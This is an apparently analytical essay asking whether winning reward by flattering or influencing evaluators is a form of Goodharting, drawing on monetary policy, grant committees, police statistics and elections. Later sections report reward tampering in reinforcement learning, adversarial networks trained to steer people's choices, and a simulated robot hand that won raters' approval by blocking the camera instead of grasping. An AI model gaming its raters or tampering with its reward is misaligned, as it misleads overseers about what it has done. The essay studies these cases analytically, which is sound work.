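# Whether Social Value Extraction Is Goodharting Against a Human Evaluator

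## Goodhart's law, precise and vague metrics, and social value extraction

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people who stand to gain from it start aiming at it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated it about monetary policy in 1975, and people now apply it to schools, police forces, universities and machine learning. Most of the famous examples involve numbers, but people make a similar complaint about judgment. When a boss or a panel decides who has done well, some people get ahead through flattery, persuasion or office politics rather than good work. It is not obvious whether these are two problems or one problem in two settings, and the answer affects how people should evaluate each other's work.

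### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

In the early 1970s central banks began to adopt monetary targets to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one way of adding up the money in the economy) that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown looked worst in the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, he remarked that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". McIntyre (2000), quoting a reference book, gives the usual reason, which is that financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset. A bank that faces a limit on one kind of deposit can offer customers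 another kind that the target doesn't cover.

In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation. He adds that the authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may tolerate manipulation they notice. People who cite the law seldom repeat this point.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was restating an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin in an article on audit in British universities, Strathern (1997). Her sentence is catchier than Goodhart's and also broader, perhaps too broad. *goodhart's law, slight return*, a post on the newsletter Back of Mind, objects that the number of smallpox cases remains a good measure of smallpox after a vaccination programme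 adopts it as a target. On that reading, the law covers only proxies, which are quantities people track because they usually move with the thing that matters. A reader of the post replied that nobody can measure the number of cases, only the number detected or reported. Officials can lower the number detected by testing less, and the number reported by manipulating the statistics or threatening the people who file the reports. The reply seems right wherever the people with the target also influence the count, which leaves rather few measures safely outside the law.

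Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar conclusion independently and probably earlier. Under Campbell's law, the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator becomes, and the more the indicator distorts the activity it was supposed to track. Campbell illustrated both effects with American cities that judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording complaints they were unlikely to solve, which corrupted the number. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, which corrupted the justice system. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

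Goodhart wrote about statistical regularities and Campbell about quantitative indicators. Neither law, as originally stated, covers a panel that rewards whatever it finds impressive, so extending them to such a panel requires an argument.

### A bad metric and a gamed one

People often use "Goodhart's law" for any metric that disappoints, which conflates two problems. Manheim (2023) separates them in *Building less-flawed metrics*. A designer has to specify a metric that corresponds to the goal, and then stop people from exploiting the metric for its rewards. Manheim thinks designers recognize the first task well enough, though they still often ignore it, while fewer recognize the second.

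Height in basketball shows the first trouble on its own. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. A coach who picks a team by height alone will therefore pick badly, even if no player tries to influence the choice. Manheim's classroom example adds the second trouble. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. That number was a fair sign of learning until the announcement, but students then start asking questions for the sake of the grade, including some that get in the way of everyone's learning.

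People who game a metric exploit the gap between it and the goal, but that gap can do harm even when no one is gaming the metric. "Goodharting" is the general word for optimizing a metric in ways that raise its result without serving the goal, whether or not anyone intends it. Later writers have sorted it into four mechanisms, only some of which involve a person trying to game the metric.

Manheim also notes that, before either of these problems arises, there may be no coherent goal to measure. If the members of a committee want different things, perhaps no metric can track all their aims at once. *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals*, an essay on the blog Ribbonfarm, treats this as normal for organizations, most of which know only roughly what they want.

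### Precise metrics, vague metrics and a grant committee

Suppose a committee awards research grants. The goal of its evaluation is good research, and we can call any procedure it uses to decide who gets the money a "metric".

Suppose the committee ranks applicants by the number of papers they have published. This is a precise metric because a stated rule determines the result, so two clerks or a short computer program would get the same answer. Now suppose the committee instead announces that it will fund "promising research". This is a vague metric because someone or something must interpret the words before they yield a result. The interpreter is the evaluator, and the resulting score or decision is the verdict. The verdict is separate from how well the goal is met, since a project the committee finds promising can still fail.

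A metric is precise when a rule determines the score, so a vague metric can still produce a number. If each member of a committee rates every proposal's promise from one to ten and the chair averages the ratings, the metric is still vague because no rule specifies what earns an eight. A vague goal can also have a precise metric. "Good research" is a very vague goal, but counting papers is a precise way to measure it.

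This use of "metric" is wider than the usual one. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), which applies Goodhart's law to machine learning, requires a performance measure to be well-defined and quantitative, such as an accuracy or error rate. "Promising research" would fail that test. Calling the committee's judgment a metric in the wider sense means only that both procedures decide who gets rewarded. It leaves open whether they also fail in the same way, so a sceptic can accept the term without conceding half the argument.

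An applicant can game either version. The obvious way to game the count is to turn one study into several papers. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes a university department that maximizes its number of publications. At first the research improves as the count rises. Later the research gets worse as the count rises, because the department has limited time and gives up qualities the count does not measure, such as originality and significance, to publish many variations on the same paper.

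There is some evidence that real publishing has moved this way, but it is hard to interpret. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) reports that researchers who began their careers in the 1950s had a few co-authors on average over 25 years, while those who began in the 1990s had more than 60 over a similar period. Scientists adding each other's names to papers to lengthen their publication lists would produce this rise, but so would a growing need for bigger teams. The averages alone don't show how much each contributed.

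When a committee judges proposals by whether they are "promising research", an applicant gains little by slicing a study into pieces, because a member who reads the proposals will probably notice. Instead, she finds out which ideas the members like, praises their papers, and describes her project in their favourite vocabulary, without changing the project itself. The committee rates the project more highly, but the research it funds is no better.

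These two applicants illustrate a common distinction. On this view, precise metrics invite technical gaming, in which people study the rule to find what it fails to cover, while vague metrics invite social exploitation, in which people study the evaluator to find what pleases her. Campbell had already described a case that fits neither side neatly. He expected that once opinion surveys were used to decide the fate of local government services, local political organizations would campaign for the answers they wanted, as they do for votes. Tallying a survey is as mechanical as counting papers, but the way to game it is to persuade the respondents.

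### The advice to use discretion

The division matters in practice because it underlies the popular advice that, since numbers invite gaming, managers should rely on them less and on human judgment more. The complaint about numbers is reasonable. *The Costs of Accountability* (The American Interest, 2015) grants that simple measurements are useful at first, such as those showing which hospitals have the highest infection rates. But it argues that measurement becomes counterproductive when people try to quantify what can't be quantified, and more so as the scale grows and those measuring are further from the work.

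*goodhart's law, slight return* goes further and treats worry about Goodhart's law as a sign that a manager is meddling. Its remedy, taken from the management theorist Stafford Beer, is for the manager to agree with a unit on the output she wants and the resources it may use, then let the unit decide how to do the work. The post acknowledges that this remedy is weak because hardly anyone has a completely trustworthy unit to delegate to. It concludes that the basic problem is distrust, and that a manager who has to use indirect measures should treat a bad reading as a reason to investigate, not to punish.

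A 2010 post about Goodhart's law on LessWrong, an online forum devoted to reasoning, argued for discretion in stronger terms. Its main example was the old story of Soviet nail factories, which made masses of tiny useless nails when planners set targets by number and a few giant ones when planners set them by weight. The post argued that no factory would try this under an overseer who kept checking whether the target still matched the purpose, so human discretion was the only thing that could beat Goodhart's law at the time. But constant checking takes a lot of resources and does not scale, and the post ended by expressing uncertainty about whether the supporters of discretion were right at all.

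The post did not spell out that last doubt, but the grant committee suggests one way to do so. A member who reads every proposal will catch the applicant who sliced one study into five papers. Applicants can also exploit her tastes, her friendships and her good opinion of her own work, none of which a rule for counting papers has. If this is right, replacing the count with a panel may only change what people game. The panel could still be the better choice, since slicing papers might be easy and winning over a whole panel hard. The argument for discretion then depends on which is harder to game, and it can't assume that judgment is immune.

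### A working definition of social value extraction

The second applicant is engaged in "social value extraction." The phrase has no standard definition in the literature. As a working definition, it means gaining reward, status or resources by acting on people instead of producing what the reward is for.

The definition depends largely on the words "instead of". Every applicant acts on the committee in some sense, because a proposal is meant to change what its readers believe. An applicant who clearly explains a good project also offers the research that the grant is for, while one who flatters the members without improving a weak project offers only a better impression. Many real applicants do some of both, so the definition applies to them to varying degrees.

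The definition also leaves out metrics and evaluators, so that whether social value extraction is a kind of Goodharting remains an open question. If it included the phrase "by exploiting a human evaluator's metric", the answer would be yes by stipulation.

The similar-sounding term "value capture" describes a person coming to care about a proxy for its own sake. *Value capture*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates it with the points that readers award to posts there. A writer who chases points as a convenient but flawed sign of good writing may end up Goodharting, and if she starts to want the points themselves, her values have been captured. Social value extraction is different because the flattering applicant need not have changed her values and may know that her project is weak.

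### Three questions inside one claim

In its bluntest form, the one-phenomenon view is that social value extraction is simply Goodharting against a human evaluator. The rival two-phenomena view is that gaming a rule and exploiting a person differ in kind. Whether extraction is "simply" Goodharting involves three separate questions, and someone could give them different answers without contradiction.

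One question is whether social value extraction and Goodharting against a human evaluator are identical. If they are, every case of one must also be a case of the other, but it seems doubtful that all such Goodharting is social value extraction. Suppose a committee reads two hundred honest proposals and funds the ten it rates highest. Its ratings contain some error, so the winners will probably include a few projects it overrated. Selecting the highest-rated proposals has then picked out the committee's mistakes along with the good research, which is a recognized form of Goodharting even though no applicant manipulated anyone.

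A weaker claim is that social value extraction is one kind of Goodharting among several. The honest proposals are consistent with this claim, because it allows for other kinds. A case of social value extraction without Goodharting would count against it. Even if no such case is found, social value extraction might have features of its own that matter more in practice than those it shares with other kinds of Goodharting.

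Whether social value extraction counts as Goodharting does not settle which remedies work against it. Bacterial and viral pneumonia are both pneumonia, but antibiotics help only against the bacterial kind. Manheim lists secrecy as one defence, because applicants for tenure cannot aim as easily at metrics they do not know. A grant committee that counts something can likewise hide what it counts. But a committee that funds "promising research" has no rule to hide, and applicants who know who the members are can flatter them without knowing their criteria. Hiding the members' names might help. This is also a form of secrecy, but a committee that had prepared only for applicants who split their work into many papers might not think of it.

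## The argument that a vague metric is a metric run on human judgment

The case for the one-phenomenon view has four premises.

- P1: Every metric, however vague, acts as a rule from evidence to verdict.
- P2: The verdict and the goal can differ.
- P3: Rewarding the verdict draws effort into that difference.
- P4: Where the rule runs on human judgment, exploiting the difference means influencing people.

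The conclusion is that social value extraction is Goodharting against a human evaluator.

The conclusion depends mainly on P1 and P2. An applicant who wins a grant by flattery has a favourable verdict without the research that the grant was for. If the committee's judgment is a metric, she has raised a metric's result without serving the goal, which is Goodharting by definition. P3 explains why this happens regularly rather than just by accident. P4 explains why people use charm and office politics to game a human evaluator, but split their work into more papers to game a publication count. Someone could reject P4, and so deny that gaming a human judge always means influencing the judge personally, and still accept that flattery is Goodharting.

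### Verdicts as a function of evidence and state of mind

Suppose a committee member reads a proposal and gives it a score. We can write her verdict as

V = J(e, s)

where e is the evidence she sees about the project and s is her state of mind when she judges it. Her state of mind includes her tastes, her mood, her friendships, what she read last week and what she thinks of the applicant. J is her judgment, or whatever process takes her from e and s to a score.

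A formula is the special case in which s has no effect on the score. If the committee counts papers, then J(e, s) = f(e), where f is the count, because the count doesn't depend on the state of mind of the clerk who does it. When committee members judge a proposal instead, s can change the score. Two members might give the same proposal an eight and a five, and the member who gave it an eight on Monday might have given it a six on Friday.

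This makes vagueness a matter of degree. One could measure it by giving the same proposals to many evaluators and seeing how much their verdicts differ. They would not differ with a formula, would probably differ a little with a detailed scoring guide, and would differ a lot if the criterion were "promising research".

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* gives a similar example from perception, the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube facing either of two ways. Which way a person sees it depends on the image, on internal states such as alertness, mood and previous experience, and on chance. The formula can easily include chance if J gives a probability for each verdict instead of a single verdict. An applicant can still raise her probability of getting an eight, even if she can't guarantee it.

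I think P1 is nearly trivial on its own. If s covers everything in the evaluator's head, then e and s must produce the verdict, and P1 means little more than that verdicts have causes. A judge who decided by coin toss would satisfy P1, but nobody could game her. The argument works only if J is regular enough for an outsider to learn which changes raise V, and whether it is that regular is an empirical question.

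In this notation, a flatterer and a paper-slicer can both change e, for instance by leaving out a failed pilot study or by turning one study into five papers. A flatterer can also change s, by praising a committee member's work at a conference, or study s and fit the evidence to it, by describing the project in the committee's favourite vocabulary. These last two tactics help only against a human evaluator.

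### Why the difference exists and why effort goes there

Let G be how well a project serves the goal. Here, G is the true quality of the research. The verdict depends only on e and s, but G also depends on facts missing from both, such as whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose two projects have equivalent proposals and the member likes both applicants equally, but only one project will work. She has to give both the same verdict, so she must be wrong about at least one. More skill at reading proposals wouldn't help, because the proposals contain nothing that distinguishes the projects.

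In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022), Oliver Braganza gives more ordinary reasons for P2. Evaluators have limited time and resources. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but that information doesn't exist yet. A standardized test can have only so many questions, and peer review can use only so many reviewers. Braganza discusses the test and peer review in the same sentence, as two proxies with the same problem, which is roughly P1.

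For P3, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) offers a simple model of a reward, in which the agent's new goal is her old goal plus the regulator's metric. An applicant who used to care about making discoveries now also cares about V. If an hour spent getting to know the committee raises V more than an hour in the laboratory does, the reward draws her towards the committee, because a point of V earns the same reward whether or not any G came with it.

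She doesn't have to calculate any of this. If a committee keeps funding charming people, and they train the next generation of applicants, charm will spread even if nobody adopted it to get funding. Braganza argues that competitors in a competitive social system will target any proxy it uses, which would make every such system susceptible to Goodhart's law.

The positive argument for P4 is that when J is a person, an applicant can raise V only through that person, because there is no test suite or count to manipulate. The applicant can change what the member sees, change her state of mind, or arrange for a friendlier member to read the proposal.

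### The shortfall when nobody games anything

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types. All four occur in the grant committee, which suggests that Goodhart's law is more than a metaphor when applied to human judgment. If it were only a metaphor, some of the types would probably have no human version.

Regressional Goodhart is the name for what happened to the committee that funded its highest-rated honest proposals and got some of its own errors with them. To see how large the effect can be, suppose 100 honest applicants compete for one grant. True quality G follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the committee's verdict is

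V = G + error

where the error also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of G. The variances add up to 2, so the standard deviation of V is about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning proposal has an expected verdict of about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in V, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score. The winner's expected true quality is therefore about 1.8.

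So the committee overrates its winner by about 1.8 on average, even though it does not overrate proposals in general and nobody has tried to fool it. The winner is still better on average than a proposal drawn at random, which would have an expected quality of 0, though a committee that could see true quality would get about 2.5. With 10,000 proposals instead of 100, the winner's expected verdict rises to about 5.4 and its expected quality to about 2.7, so the committee gets better research but overrates it by more.

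The result is worse if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but much more common than a bell curve implies. The LessWrong post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that if those tails are sufficiently heavier than the tails of true quality, the highest verdicts come almost entirely from enormous errors. In that case, as selection gets stronger, the winner's expected quality falls back to that of a random proposal.

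The post applies this model directly to people by treating a human rating as true quality plus an error. According to the post, though, the independence assumption fails in real life, because more ambitious plans probably vary more in quality and are harder to rate. Without independence, picking the highest-rated plan can be worse than picking at random, even when the evaluator is unbiased.

Adding raters helps in the bell-curve version. If three members rate every proposal and their errors are independent, averaging cuts the error variance to a third and raises the winner's expected quality from 1.8 to about 2.2. But if all three overrate the same fashionable method, averaging doesn't reduce that error. One reader of the post doubted that people's ratings are ever independent, since even people who rate separately make correlated mistakes.

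### Extremes, interventions and adversaries

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a measure outside the range in which it used to work. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A committee's judgment also has a limited range. Suppose its members have learned that ambitious proposals turn out better than timid ones, which is true of the proposals they usually see. If they now pick the most ambitious of several hundred proposals, they may well fund one that is too ambitious to succeed, such as a plan to explain consciousness in eighteen months, and the applicant might sincerely believe in it.

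In causal Goodhart, the person in charge breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Suppose applicants who answer interview questions confidently tend to do better research, because people with solid pilot data have good reason to be confident. The committee notices this and pays for interview coaching for everybody. It means well and nobody deceives it, but all the applicants now sound confident, their scores go up, and confidence no longer shows who has the data. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention, because the regulator, here the committee, has fixed the value of a variable that sits between the goal and the metric.

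Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own, and it comes in two versions. In one, the agent takes advantage of a selection that the regulator was going to make anyway. Suppose a university office wants to expand a certain field, and knows that the committee overrates any proposal with brain scans in it. The office sends in only those proposals from its favoured field that use brain scans. Manheim and Garrabrant's model for this is

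M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X

The regulator, here a committee, uses a metric M_R that is its goal G_R plus an extra factor X, the committee's weakness for brain scans. The agent, here an office, sees this and selects by M_A, which is its own goal G_A multiplied by X. When the committee picks proposals with a high M_R, it tends to pick ones with a high X. Without lying or changing anyone's mind, the office has arranged for a high X to go along with what it wants.

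The other version is the cobra effect, named after a probably legendary bounty on dead cobras in British India that led people to breed cobras. Here the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. The agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had not noticed or that had never varied much, and increases it. Manheim and Garrabrant don't discuss flattery, but it fits their description well. Before any money depended on the committee, few people had a reason to praise its members' papers insincerely, so the members had no reason to discount praise. After the committee announced its grants, applicants began to flatter the members more.

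This is probably the most exact statement of the one-phenomenon view. Social value extraction is a cobra effect in which Y is part of s, and the model is the same whether Y is in a ledger or in somebody's head. But the extremal and causal cases, like the honest proposals, are Goodharting without social value extraction.

### Experiments that attack human judgment

Researchers have tested whether outsiders can learn J well enough to exploit it, at least for very simple judgments. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network on records of people's choices until it could predict what a person would choose next. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network towards choices they had picked in advance. They used the network because training the adversary on live people would have taken far too many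 trials. Once the adversary could steer the network, they tested it on new people.

In the first task, a participant chose repeatedly between two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, whenever her choice paid off. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not favor one by giving it more rewards. The researchers built the imitation from 484 people's choices and tested the adversary on 157 others. Those participants picked the square it was steering them toward on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

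The adversary did this mostly through timing. It put rewards on the target square when the participant was likely to choose that square, and used up the other square's rewards when she was unlikely to choose it, so she rarely saw them. The squares are like two candidates that the participant was evaluating. Both had the same number of rewards, and the adversary changed only which ones she saw.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards, and it got the algorithm to pick the target about 73% of the time. When they swapped the adversaries, most of the advantage disappeared. The adversary trained on people's choices got the algorithm to pick the target only 55% of the time, and the one trained on the algorithm got the model that imitated people to pick it 58% of the time. I read this as support for the one-phenomenon view,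 because the same procedure found the weaknesses of both a human evaluator and a formula. A defender of the two-phenomena view could correctly reply that the weaknesses were different.

Another of their experiments looks more like social value extraction. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible as the trustee won people's trust by returning a lot at first, then returned less and less, down to nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than trustees did in the random condition that supplied the training data. The researchers trained another adversary to equalize the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap between them. Influence by itself is therefore not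 extraction, since the same skill can also make outcomes fairer. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) has since used the square-choosing and trust tasks to test language models.

In the remaining experiment, participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only reorder the 350 shapes and got no information about how a participant was doing. Participants made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's order, compared with 9.5 with a random order.

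The experiments used simple games played for small sums, and the adversary controlled nearly everything the participants saw. A grant applicant controls only one proposal among many, and committee members can talk to each other. The experiments show that human judgment can be regular enough for a machine to learn and exploit, but they give little idea of how large the effect would be on a real committee.

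People also seem to differ in how exploitable they are. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues modelled behaviour in two of these tasks with a much smaller neural network whose workings they could inspect. In the squares task, the adversary changed how the modelled choices responded to going unrewarded, but not how they responded to rewards. A person's ordinary pattern of choices predicted how susceptible she was (correlation −0.60). If judgment about grants is anything like this, an applicant who has worked out how to exploit one member will have to start again with the next.

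Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, studied attacks on perception instead. Engineers can make an image-recognition network mistake an elephant for a clock by making very slight, calculated changes to the pixels of a photograph. Most people had assumed that such changes look like meaningless noise to humans. The researchers showed participants two versions of one photograph, each altered towards a different wrong answer, and asked, for example, which version looked more like a cat. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer.

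The smallest change moved each pixel by at most 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The 389 participants still chose the version that the network's response predicted on 52% of trials, which is barely above chance but statistically reliable. The bias grew with larger changes. A neural network that the researchers had not used to design the changes chose the predicted version 85.3% of the time. Participants' answers to the same pair changed when the question changed, so they weren't simply picking the more distorted picture.

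Participants in this study made few errors when classifying a single altered photograph, even with the largest of these changes. The bias appeared when they had to choose between two versions of the same picture, where its obvious content could not settle the question. Similarly, a little flattery may matter most when a committee is choosing between proposals that are otherwise about equal.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović and colleagues studied earlier, more visible kinds of fooling image, and argued that people agree with networks only weakly and that the agreement depends on the images and the design of the experiment. One of their concerns was that a person might agree with a network that an orange curve is a volcano if the other answers on the list are silly, so they added "lighter", "missile"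 and "table lamp" to the options. Veerabadran and colleagues also leave open whether the changes they studied could make a politician look more trustworthy, an effect much closer to flattery than making an image look more like a cat.

### Proxy failure

If P1 to P3 are right, the same pattern should appear wherever someone rewards a stand-in for what she wants. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that it does, and calls the pattern "proxy failure". Its opening example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared the plague paid for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent per tail instead. Soon live rats without tails were running around the city, and some residents had started breeding rats.

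Their account requires a regulator, an agent and a proxy. The regulator is anything with an apparent goal that rewards or selects agents according to the proxy, such as a government, a market, or a population of peahens choosing mates. The agent is whatever the regulator's feedback acts on. It must have more than one way of producing the proxy, and the feedback must be able to affect which way it uses. Neither the regulator nor the agent needs to be conscious. The proxy is an output or property of the agent that the regulator uses to approximate the goal.

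| | Rat bounty | Counting papers | Funding "promising research" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Colonial government | Committee | Committee |
| Goal | Fewer rats | Good research | Good research |
| Agent | Residents | Applicants | Applicants |
| Proxy | Tails delivered | Papers published | The committee's verdict |
| A way to raise the proxy without serving the goal | Breeding rats | Slicing studies | Flattering members |

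John and colleagues make three general claims about such systems. A regulator with a goal will typically use a proxy to pursue it. Using the proxy for feedback creates pressure for the proxy and the goal to diverge. They then diverge if nothing in the system counteracts that pressure. These claims are close to P1, P2 and P3, although the third is more cautious than the usual statement of Goodhart's law, since John and colleagues predict the pressure but leave the outcome open. Their account has no counterpart to P4, because it applies in the same way whether or not a proxy passes through someone's mind.

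Some of their examples do depend on people's judgment. They list votes as a proxy for good government and say that vote buying and insincere election promises clearly fit the pattern, though they know of no one who has explicitly studied elections this way. A vote is about as vague a metric as there is, and a politician who makes promises she won't keep games it by influencing voters.

The last column of the table fits less neatly than the others. John and colleagues define the proxy as a property of the agent, such as a peacock's tail. But the committee forms the verdict, so an applicant who flatters a member changes the regulator, not herself. Treating the agency that funds the grants as the regulator, and the panel's rating as a property each proposal acquires, works for a hired panel. It works less well for a founder choosing her own successor, because the candidates flatter the same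 person whose goal is at stake.

I also doubt that the account justifies saying social value extraction is "simply" Goodharting. It covers cases as different as peacocks, dopamine and embryo selection, so fitting it doesn't require much. John and colleagues themselves say that the physical mechanisms vary from case to case, and they expect the differences to matter for determining when people can prevent proxy failure.

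Each premise is open to objection. Against P1, an evaluator who notices that people are gaming her can change how she judges, so she may have dropped the rule by the time anyone has learned it. Against P2, if the goal is whatever the evaluator wants, changing her mind may change the goal along with the verdict, leaving no difference between them to exploit. Against P3, a reward need not lead to gaming if good work is an easier way to win it or if the competitors have scruples. Against P4, the university office with its brain scans exploited a human committee without influencing what any member thought.

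## Which metrics are gamed through people and which are not

The university office's brain-scan proposals are a problem for P4 because it relies on an assumption from the popular view that people game precise metrics technically and vague ones socially. That view conflates whether a metric is precise or vague with what the gaming acts on, which could be a person, a record, a piece of software or an object. If the two aren't correlated, knowing that a metric is vague won't tell us how people will game it.

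Here, gaming works "through people" when it depends on changing what some person believes, wants or decides.

### A case for each combination

A programmer whose pay depends on a fixed set of tests could write code that recognizes those tests and returns the expected answers. The metric is precise and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Managers can do something similar with physical goods. The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation*, an essay on how proxies replace the things they stand for, quotes a story from *Moral Mazes*, the sociologist Robert Jackall's study of ethics in corporations. A plant made a useful by-product at no extra cost except storage. But the company classed it as inventory, which counted against managers at the end of the year, so they threw it out. Two months later a shortage tripled the price, and they had to buy the material from competitors. The essay also mentions teachers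 who altered their students' machine-read answer sheets.

Police crime counts are also numbers, but senior officers can lower them through other people. The essay quotes the historian Jerry Muller on a whistle-blower who told a British parliamentary committee in 2014 that London police were recording robberies as "theft snatch". According to a retired senior detective, when politicians set a target intended to mean 20% fewer victims, senior officers take it as a request to record 20% fewer crimes. Senior officers mostly don't write the reports, so they need the officers below them to choose the lesser offence.

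Elections supply real examples of gaming a vague metric through people, whereas the standard example, an applicant who flatters a grant committee, is hypothetical. The metric is vague because voters have no set rule for what makes a good president. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes an American campaign advertisement from 1964 that showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice hinted that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite the advertisement as manipulation. Whether it was also Goodharting depends on whether the fear was justified, because if Goldwater was the more dangerous candidate, the advertisement may have helped voters choose well.

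A party can also win more seats without changing any votes, by redrawing the electoral districts so that a few of them hold most of its opponents' supporters. Noggle points out that this tactic, gerrymandering, does not change anyone's decisions.

| | Through people | Not through people |
|---|---|---|
| Precise metric | Senior police officers get subordinates to record lesser offences | Managers throw out a by-product to reduce year-end inventory |
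| Vague metric | A campaign frightens voters about an opponent | A party redraws electoral districts |

The table shows that all four combinations occur, but not how often each one does. Most gaming of vague metrics may still happen through people, and the popular view could be a decent rule of thumb.

### People inside counts and machinery inside judgments

A police count depends on officers' judgment about what happened and what to call it, though it looks precise because anyone can add up the reports. Muller quotes a Chicago detective who said that a house break-in can become "trespassing" and a theft can become "lost property".

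A recent dispute in Washington, D.C. shows how hard it can be to tell which route someone has used, or whether anyone has gamed the count at all. AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026) reports that a Republican-led House committee accused the city's former police chief of pressing subordinates to make crime look lower. The U.S. attorney's office separately found a significant number of misclassified reports with that effect. Neither investigation found grounds to charge anybody. The city's inspector general later reviewed data from 2015 to 2025 and concluded that the department's controls had broken down, but did not indicate any fraud or intent.

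If the committee's accusation is true, the count was gamed through people. But someone with access to the records could also have lowered it without pressuring anyone. According to FOX 5 DC's *Decade-long breakdown in DC crime reporting revealed in inspector general report*, the system did not consistently log modifications, so people could make some changes to police reports "invisibly". The inspector general also found no independent check that the final classification matched the officer's written account. Such a check would catch an officer who describes a burglary and files it as trespassing, but not one who also rewrites the description, which the Chicago detective said officers can do.

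A committee's verdict also depends on mechanical steps. After the members rate the proposals, somebody stores the ratings and a spreadsheet averages them. An applicant who got into the spreadsheet could change a five to a nine without changing the members' opinion of her project.

Reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, has a theoretical version of this. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a simple grid where the designers want an agent to gather diamonds rather than rocks, but one square holds the settings that determine what earns reward. An agent that goes there may be able to collect more reward without doing the task. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, distinguishes this rewriting of the reward function from influencing the users whose feedback trains the function and from manipulating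 its inputs. These categories depend on what the agent acts on, regardless of whether the users apply a precise or a vague standard.

According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, whether an agent has tampered with a reward function depends on which part of its surroundings we treat as the reward function. The same problem arises with the police. Suppose a chief presses his officers to downgrade crimes. He is interfering with the metric if the officers are part of the apparatus that measures crime, but giving his own staff bad orders if they are part of the department whose work the city is measuring. Where a case belongs in the table therefore depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the metric.

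### The robot hand

The hardest case to place comes from an early experiment in training programs on human approval. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach simulated robots tasks that are easy to judge but hard to specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains the method. A person watched two short clips of a robot's behaviour and chose the one closer to the goal. The program built a model of the goal from these choices and practised whatever the model scored highly, and the person compared more clips where it was most uncertain. Teaching a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time, while the program got about 70 hours of simulated practice.

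Researchers wanted a robot to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The hand Goodharted by winning approval without holding anything, but it is less clear that it manipulated the raters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts of manipulation by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. The hand didn't pressure the raters or bypass their reason, since they reasoned normally from a misleading picture. Trickery fits better, because they ended up with a false belief. But accounts of trickery usually require someone who is trying to mislead, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. Nothing suggests that the hand had any idea of its raters. Training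 reinforced the pose because people preferred clips that contained it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation more loosely, as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The hand might meet this definition if collecting reward is a goal. The report also says that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence, so a definition probably won't settle the question.

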